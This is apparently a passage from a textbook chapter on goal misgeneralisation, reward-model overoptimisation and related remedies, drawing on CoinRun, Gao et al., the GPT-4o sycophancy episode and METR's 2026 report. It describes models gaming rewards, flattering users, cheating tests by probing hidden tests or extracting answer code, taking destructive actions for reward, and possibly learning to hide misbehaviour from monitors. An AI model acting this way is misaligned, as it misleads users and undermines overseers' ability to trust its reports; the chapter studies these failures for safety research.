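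*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In training, every door is red. If nothing else in the mazes is red, "go to the door" and "go to something red" always earn the same reward. The objective is exactly what the designers wanted, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do in a maze with a blue door and a red chair.

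### Three to one, before and after

An ideal learner would treat the two goals as rival hypotheses about what earns the reward, and update the odds between them by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{red}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{door}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{door})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{case } i\mid\text{red})}{P(\text{case } i\mid\text{door})}.$$

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 for "red" over "door", perhaps because colours are easier to detect than doors. In mazes where the only red thing is the door, both hypotheses predict the same reward, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after ten million such mazes. Then the learner tries a maze with a blue door and a red chair, and the reward comes at the door. If each hypothesis allows for a 1% chance of error, the odds become 1 to 33. A second such maze makes them 1 to 3,267.

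Gradient training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the loss rather than tracking the odds of different hypotheses, and this can make a model very confident without evidence. Take a logistic model that decides whether to turn left or right using two cues. The colour cue is 2 if the red object is on the left and −2 if it is on the right, while the fainter door cue is 1 if the door is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Both weights start at zero, and in training the cues always agree. Each step moves the colour weight twice as far as the door weight, and the colour cue is also twice as large, so colour contributes four times as much to the score. Suppose training has reached the point where the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If it then sees a red chair on one side and a blue door on the other, it gives turning towards the chair a probability of 94%. Further training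 on cases where the cues agree raises that figure.

The model also responds more slowly to a clear disagreement. With a step size of 0.1, one maze with a blue door and a red chair lowers the 94% to 91%, and the model favours the door only after eight such mazes in a row. In a large dataset, thousands of agreeing cases may come between one disagreement and the next. A large network can also memorise the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network seems to have done with its few waterbirds on land.

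### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They also tested 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. All 30 shared the same early training on the JFT-300M image collection and differed only in their final training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy of each set, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

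| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically differ by half a point on ordinary pictures and 11 points on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary pictures had little correlation with scores on distorted ones, so an engineer couldn't use them to pick the models that handled distortion better. BiT did far better on average, but its copies still differed much more on the harder tests than on ordinary pictures.

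The same thing happened with a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies had similar accuracy on the standard test set but varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from training. Two of them gave well-matched probabilities for every familiar camera but clearly different ones for the new camera.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, where the best-scoring model relies on the wrong cue. The duck on the lawn is an example of a structural failure, and every well-trained copy would get it wrong. In an underspecified problem, some model with an equally good score behaves as the designers want, but the training score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

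However, most of the damage in the table is common to all the copies. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average, far more than the gap between the best and worst copies. Copies may agree even when the training data fits more than one goal, because their shared architecture and training method may give them the same bias. In the example with the red chair, every copy would start from zero and choose the chair.

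### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such a shared bias in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent was good at the game. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, whichever random seed they used.

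This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of an unintended goal that fitted the training data. An agent that fell into the first pit would be showing a failure of capability instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a flawed proxy. The racing boat circled in the harbour because doing so scored well on a badly chosen reward. CoinRun's reward was well chosen, and the agent scores badly on it. The 100,000 training levels varied enough to teach the agent to jump and dodge, but the coin was always at the far right, so the training data could not separate "get the coin" from "go right".

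The agent still touches the coin fairly often, because the coin may lie on its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000, greatly reduced the failures, and moving it in more reduced them further. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores it but still touches it in 55% of those levels would miss the reward in the other 45%, losing less than 1% of its total reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that when such levels are rare, a policy with the wrong goal is close to optimal on average reward. It recommends training on the levels with the highest regret, meaning the gap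 between the best possible reward and what the agent earned. These tend to be the levels where the two goals conflict. Agents trained this way misgeneralised less often, though some still did.

A few training examples in which the goals conflict don't always help as much as they did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This was probably still a good first move, so the reward did little to discourage it.

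Giving an agent access to its rewards doesn't necessarily correct its behaviour either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too and kept collecting penalties, although it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have used them to detect the mistake. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Nobody had designed the original training to produce this behaviour, whereas researchers built most of the known examples of goal misgeneralisation on purpose. Shah and colleagues say we can infer little from deliberately built examples about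 how often the problem occurs in practice.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that when training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The result doesn't establish how likely this is.

### Where the bias comes from

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it generalised by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes. Both teams used convolutional networks. It therefore seems hard to predict which cue an agent will follow without testing the particular shapes, colours and network.

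Brown and Young mainly studied the order of training. They trained 96 agents to seek one object and then a second, plus 12 agents in only one stage, and recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in 276 new pairings. What an agent learned to seek in the first stage continued to influence its choices after the second, even when seeking it no longer earned a reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the second object's other features. For example, an agent that already seeks red crosses can earn most of the reward for red rings by going to anything red, so there is little pressure to learn about rings. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up seeking.

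Language models go through many stages of training, so the same question arises for them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested it with an invented shipping business in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trade route. One possible goal is to follow a charter of seven rules, and the other is to pick the cheapest ship. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents that described dispatchers with one of the two goals. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which both goals led to the same ship, and finally tested it on cases where the goals conflicted:

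| Goal in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples only | Followed it when 2% of examples favoured the other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column of results matches the 3-to-1 argument. The examples fitted both goals, so the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. In the second column, 164 conflicting examples were enough to undo most of the effect of the charter documents. The same examples had a weaker effect on the profit model, which ended up close to an even split. A 2% share of conflicting examples helped the designers in CoinRun, but it would have hurt designers here who wanted the model to follow the charter. Large models are evidently affected by rare conflicts, including ones that get into the data by mistake.

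The effect also depended on the training method. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a comparison model when the ambiguous examples came as worked answers. When the model learned from rewards for its own answers, without writing out its reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Both versions then mostly chose profit, perhaps because comparing prices is easier to learn than applying seven rules.

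These models made a single choice per question, so the experiment doesn't show how a language-model agent would behave over a long task. It does suggest that what such an agent says about its goals would be a poor guide to its behaviour. In conversation, the charter models with and without the conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about equally often, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

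### Does the objective become the goal?

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, we describe when we say that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, the criterion that training uses to choose between models, from the mesa-objective, a criterion that the trained model may itself use to choose between actions. A model has a mesa-objective only if it is an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some criterion it represents internally. Many systems do no such search. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in only because a designer optimised it for that.

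Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model's actions depend on its weights, and that the base objective has no further influence once training stops. If those weights carry out a search, the model will act competently towards its own criterion in unfamiliar situations. That criterion needs to have matched the base objective only on the training data. The door-seeking agent might plan a clever route to the red chair. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children. They offer the comparison only as an illustration and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also say that researchers understand very poorly when training will produce an optimiser.

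Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to a different idea in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, namely that a system trained with rewards will end up seeking reward for its own sake. His case rests on how the training works. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

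where $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the action, $R$ is the reward that followed and $\eta$ is the step size. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces what the model just did. If the model reached the coin by running right, the update makes running right more likely, and nothing in the formula requires the model to represent the reward or care about it. Turner therefore describes reward as something that carves habits of thought into a model, not as a statement of what the model will value.

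Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not eventually produce models that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the red object. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-reward behaviour don't show that models will seek reward, because they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. An agent that has never seized control of its reward signal has never had that action reinforced.

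Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues more than their terms suggest, since they all expect a trained system's goals to differ from its training objective. He disagrees instead with people who expect reward itself to be the goal, and they have some good replies. One concerns the scope of his argument, which he limits to methods that don't plan with a model of the world. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches ahead for the moves with the best predicted result, so it pursues a prediction of its reward by design. The pseudonymous writer gwern goes further, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong.

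Another reply is that language models learn about rewards and training from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have reward-seeking thoughts for it to reinforce. An agent that starts with no concept of reward is unlikely to have such thoughts. Turner accepted this point in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

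More varied training may also favour reward-seeking. Moving the coin rules out "go right", and painting the doors blue rules out "go to red". Few simple goals fit thousands of different tasks, and "get whatever the scorer rewards" is one of them. Turner grants that a broad set of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, but says it would reinforce the rewarded activities just as much. Even so, variety can separate the intended goal from reward-seeking only if the two conflict in some training cases, and in those cases the scorer, by definition, rewards reward-seeking.

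The experiments with small agents support Turner. An agent that sought reward would have stopped following the partner that kept leading it into penalties. Langosco and colleagues report an even more direct result. They trained a CoinRun agent alongside a second network, the critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it in 114 trials and ran straight through every time, leaving the positions the critic rated highest.

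Such results don't automatically apply to language models. Baines and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2026) on a reward-seeking model that took destructive actions to get reward, yet looked the same as an ordinary model in conversation. A model can therefore seek reward, whatever training usually produces. Turner's own definition suggests a test for reward-seeking in which a model chooses between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward, across many kinds of task.

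Behaviour is less useful for deciding whether a model has a mesa-objective. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agent might be searching for the highest-scoring object, but learned attractions to shapes and colours would produce the same consistency. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to find the search and its criterion inside the network. If changing only the criterion then made a maze agent plan equally good routes to a different object, that would be strong evidence for a learned goal of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe.

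## Optimising a learned measure of human approval

The CoinRun agent earned points for touching a coin, which a program can check. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a chatbot's advice is good, so developers collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This reward is a learned proxy with errors that a chatbot may come to exploit if it trains against the proxy for long enough.

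### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model takes a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a - r_b))},$$

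where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores. This is the logistic formula from click prediction, applied to a difference between two scores, and training again minimises the log loss. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it.

Developers can use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one, leaving the chatbot's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to update the weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has its model write answers to a prompt, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one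 counts.

### Comparisons and optimisation effort

"More training" can mean collecting more comparisons, which makes the reward model more accurate, or optimising the chatbot more strongly for high scores, which requires no new comparisons. $M$ denotes the number of comparisons, and $K$ denotes the optimisation effort, measured as the KL divergence of the trained chatbot from its starting version.

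If $K$ is 2.3, a typical answer from the trained chatbot is about ten times as likely as it was at the start. A divergence budget is an upper limit on $K$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 10 answers gives 1.4 and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

The ad auction had counterparts to both, in the number of views per ad and the number of competing ads.

### A proxy that leaves something out

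In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when it becomes harmful to keep optimising a proxy that omits something people value. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A robot optimises a fixed proxy that depends on only some of these attributes, and because resources are limited, it must trade some attributes against others.

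One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
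|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot helps, because revenue and engagement were low and the others were high enough to reduce with little loss. After the second row, losses in the others outweigh every gain in the proxy. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.14 and the total falls by 1.86.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the total eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Lowering a neglected attribute must free resources for the others, however low it already is. The neglected attribute must also have room to fall a long way, and large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The recommender example doesn't fully meet the first condition, because an attribute's square grows again once the attribute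 falls below zero. Its losses therefore stop at a finite level.

These are strong assumptions. The robot in the model also keeps optimising until it reaches the highest possible proxy value, and nobody corrects the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss if they update the proxy often enough and the robot doesn't waste resources, or if the robot doesn't change the attributes the proxy omits.

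The theorem does not involve data, so more click records would move a site down the table only if the site also searched harder for high-scoring pages.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how often harder optimisation backfires by training agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxies and compared each with the true reward it stood for. They mostly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

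Five of the nine proxies reduced the true reward, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a particular network size. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto a busy road, slightly slowing the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. To illustrate with invented numbers, 19 cars at 100 km/h and one stationary car average 95 km/h, which is higher than the average for 20 cars at 90 km/h, but the stationary car never completes its commute. Someone testing only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

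A flawed proxy can also be harmless. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points.

The researchers built the flaws deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The count also depends on what they varied. They class as harmless an Atari proxy that under-penalises jerky movement, yet they report that longer training on such a proxy eventually lowered the true reward. They did not vary the size of a fixed dataset, but an agent that trains for longer collects more experience, so in reinforcement learning data and effort often grow together.

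### Gold scores that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared a learned measure of approval with the approval it was meant to predict. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

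The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. Overoptimisation is the regime after the peak, where raising the proxy further lowers the intended goal. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain over the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how fast they fade. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $d = 2$, where $K$ is 4. A developer reaches this peak by choosing from about 150 answers, and choosing from more makes the result worse. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the data.

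Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times made none. Larger reward models were also less prone to overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same $K$.

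Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point on the proxy brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold. With equal variances that is half a point, at any level of effort. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may go on crediting length after it has stopped helping. They had seen this problem in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

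Developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. In this experiment the penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score at a given $K$ was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping near the peak is useful here, unlike on Waterbirds, because most of the damage came late in the language model's training.

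A divergence budget doesn't transfer from one method to another. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-$n$ sampling only at a much larger divergence $K$, presumably because many of its changes to the model were unrelated to the reward.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A correction for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training runs in ordinary practice tend to look healthy because the reward keeps rising, while scores on separate tests peak and then decline.

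### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of $M$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as independent draws from a bell curve of gold scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to the current question with probability $p$. The average gain over the starting model then satisfies

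$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives two limits, and the lower one applies. The limit on effort is expressed in KL divergence. Moving a bell curve up by $\delta$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$, so a maximum divergence of $K$ allows a shift of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The proof shows that no other change within the same maximum achieves a larger improvement.

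A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the dataset brings no gain on average. Even someone who knew the exact ranking of the $2M$ answers could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly higher each time the number of draws doubles.

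If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$) and $K$ is large enough not to matter, the ceiling with 600 comparisons is $\sqrt{2\log 1201}$, or about 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, it is about 5.2. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore raises the ceiling by 37%, and multiplying it by 500 again, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it only to 6.2.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain grows at the same rate. When $M$ and $K$ are both large, this gain comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate. They advise letting the divergence budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, so that 500 times the data would justify adding about 6.2 to $K$. Developers waste comparisons if the budget is smaller and, they say, risk overoptimisation if it is larger.

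That last warning goes beyond the theorem, in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold score, so the theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold scores, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy by best-of-$n$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

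This is good evidence that the gains grow very slowly with data. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted the two larger proxies better with noiseless labels, and that advantage was statistically significant.

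The design also increases the amount of data and the variety of prompts together. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may have come mostly from the new prompts, in which case 300,000 comparisons on the original two would have produced much smaller gains.

The figure of 5.2 is also not a forecast for this experiment, because choosing from 8,192 answers limits $K$ to 8.0 and the gain to 4.0 standard deviations. If $p$ were 1, comparisons beyond the first 1,500 or so would not have raised the ceiling, but the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. A comparison made for one prompt is probably much less useful for another than $p = 1$ assumes. Aouad and colleagues did not test human raters or train a language model by reinforcement learning, and they picked the best $n$ using gold scores,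 which developers don't have.

### A bias that every rater shares

In all these experiments, the gold model is right by definition. Its labels may be noisy, but they measure the right thing, so more of them bring the proxy closer to the goal. Gao and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work, since real labels may differ systematically from what people want.

Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief. A frank answer is worth 1 point to the user and a flattering one is worth 0.5, but raters give a bonus of 0.8 to any answer that agrees with the user. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 57% of raters prefer the flattering answer. If they judged by worth alone, only 38% would. The frank answer still wins a majority by luck in about 7% of samples of 100 comparisons, but almost never does in samples of 10,000. More data makes the reward model more reliably wrong, as it did with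 the survey of vaccinated Americans.

A bias that raters share doesn't always lower quality. If raters like a cheerful tone and any answer can be cheerful, some of the optimisation goes into cheerfulness, but the answers can still improve, as in the formula for noise above. A preference for agreement is worse when the user is mistaken, because an answer can't both agree and be correct. This trade-off resembles the one between revenue and well-being in the recommender example, where enough optimisation sacrifices the value that the objective omits.

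### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

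If a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an alternative on the primary signal but 2 points higher on the thumbs signal, it scores higher overall when the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the primary one. With millions more clicks, those 2 points could be estimated more precisely, but the threshold would stay the same. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the new signal contributed, so the episode is a plausible but unmeasured example of a shared bias.

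The release tests had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and included thumbs ratings among its measures of success, much as YouTube had judged its move to watch time partly by the rise in watch time. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

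### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Exam-style tests can reward guessing even when the marking is unbiased. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

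They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A guess with probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. On the other 300, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses with a 10% chance of success:

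| Points deducted for a mistake | Admits ignorance | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 730 |
| 1 ($t = 0.5$) | 700 | 460 |
| 9 ($t = 0.9$) | 700 | −1,700 |

Under the usual grading, the model with 270 false answers comes out ahead, and a longer test would only confirm its lead.

Test scores influence training without being training objectives, because developers choose training methods that raise them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument, notes that evaluations don't directly cause the false answers. The same incentive applies if a reward uses the same marking scheme.

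Kalai and colleagues trace some falsehoods to the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A larger collection would repeat some of those birthdays but would also add new ones that appear only once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues say the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

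### Full marks for cheating

Models can also earn points by breaking the rules of a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

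The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A fully automatic scorer that checked only the final result would produce the figure in the last row, and training on such a scorer would give successful cheating the full reward. METR's post doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat this way, and METR says that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

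METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It would be more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, since they might have learned to evade detection. Detected misbehaviour is also a proxy, and training a model to reduce it may produce one that hides misbehaviour better. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could push the model to conceal its intentions.

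## Changing the data or changing the objective

OpenAI made a decision about the objective when it kept a model's written reasoning out of its reward. Engineers can also keep the objective and change the examples, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of the training levels. These two kinds of remedy partly overlap.

### Weighting the loss and resampling the data

Suppose an engineer multiplies the loss on each example $z$ by a weight $v(z)$. If $P$ is the training distribution and $V$ is the average weight, then

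$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[v(z)\,\ell(w;z)] = \sum_z P(z)\,v(z)\,\ell(w;z) = V\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(w;z)], \qquad Q(z) = \frac{P(z)\,v(z)}{V}.$$

The constant $V$ doesn't affect which parameters are best, so weighting the loss gives the same best-scoring model as drawing examples from $Q$ and leaving the loss unchanged.

In the duck example, a million photographs include 50,000 with the wrong setting for the bird. The designers can count each of these three times in the loss or collect another 100,000 like them. Either way, the background now matches in 86% of the total, below the bird's 90%. The best-scoring model then gives the duck on the lawn a 59% probability of being a waterbird.

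The equivalence has limits. Reweighting can't make up for a case that never occurs in the data, so it doesn't help if the coin is at the far right of every level. Weights also have little effect on a network that fits every training example, because its loss is close to zero on all of them. Reweighting the loss can also affect training differently from changing the data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compared ways to balance the classes in a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut. Giving the rarer class more weight did very badly for the worst-served group, while discarding pictures from the more common class worked best. Hill and colleagues attribute the damage to the course of training, not to the mix of classes.

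### Training for the worst-served group

The usual objective averages over all examples, so a rare group barely affects it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}[\ell(w;z)].$$

In the duck example, the model that uses both cues has an average loss of 0.119, but its loss is 0.044 for birds in their usual setting and 1.54 for birds in the wrong one. The model that uses only the bird has a loss of 0.325 in both settings. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, so it selects the bird-only model even with the same photographs.

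Sagawa and colleagues train towards this objective by keeping a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to 1:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.
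5. Return to step 2.

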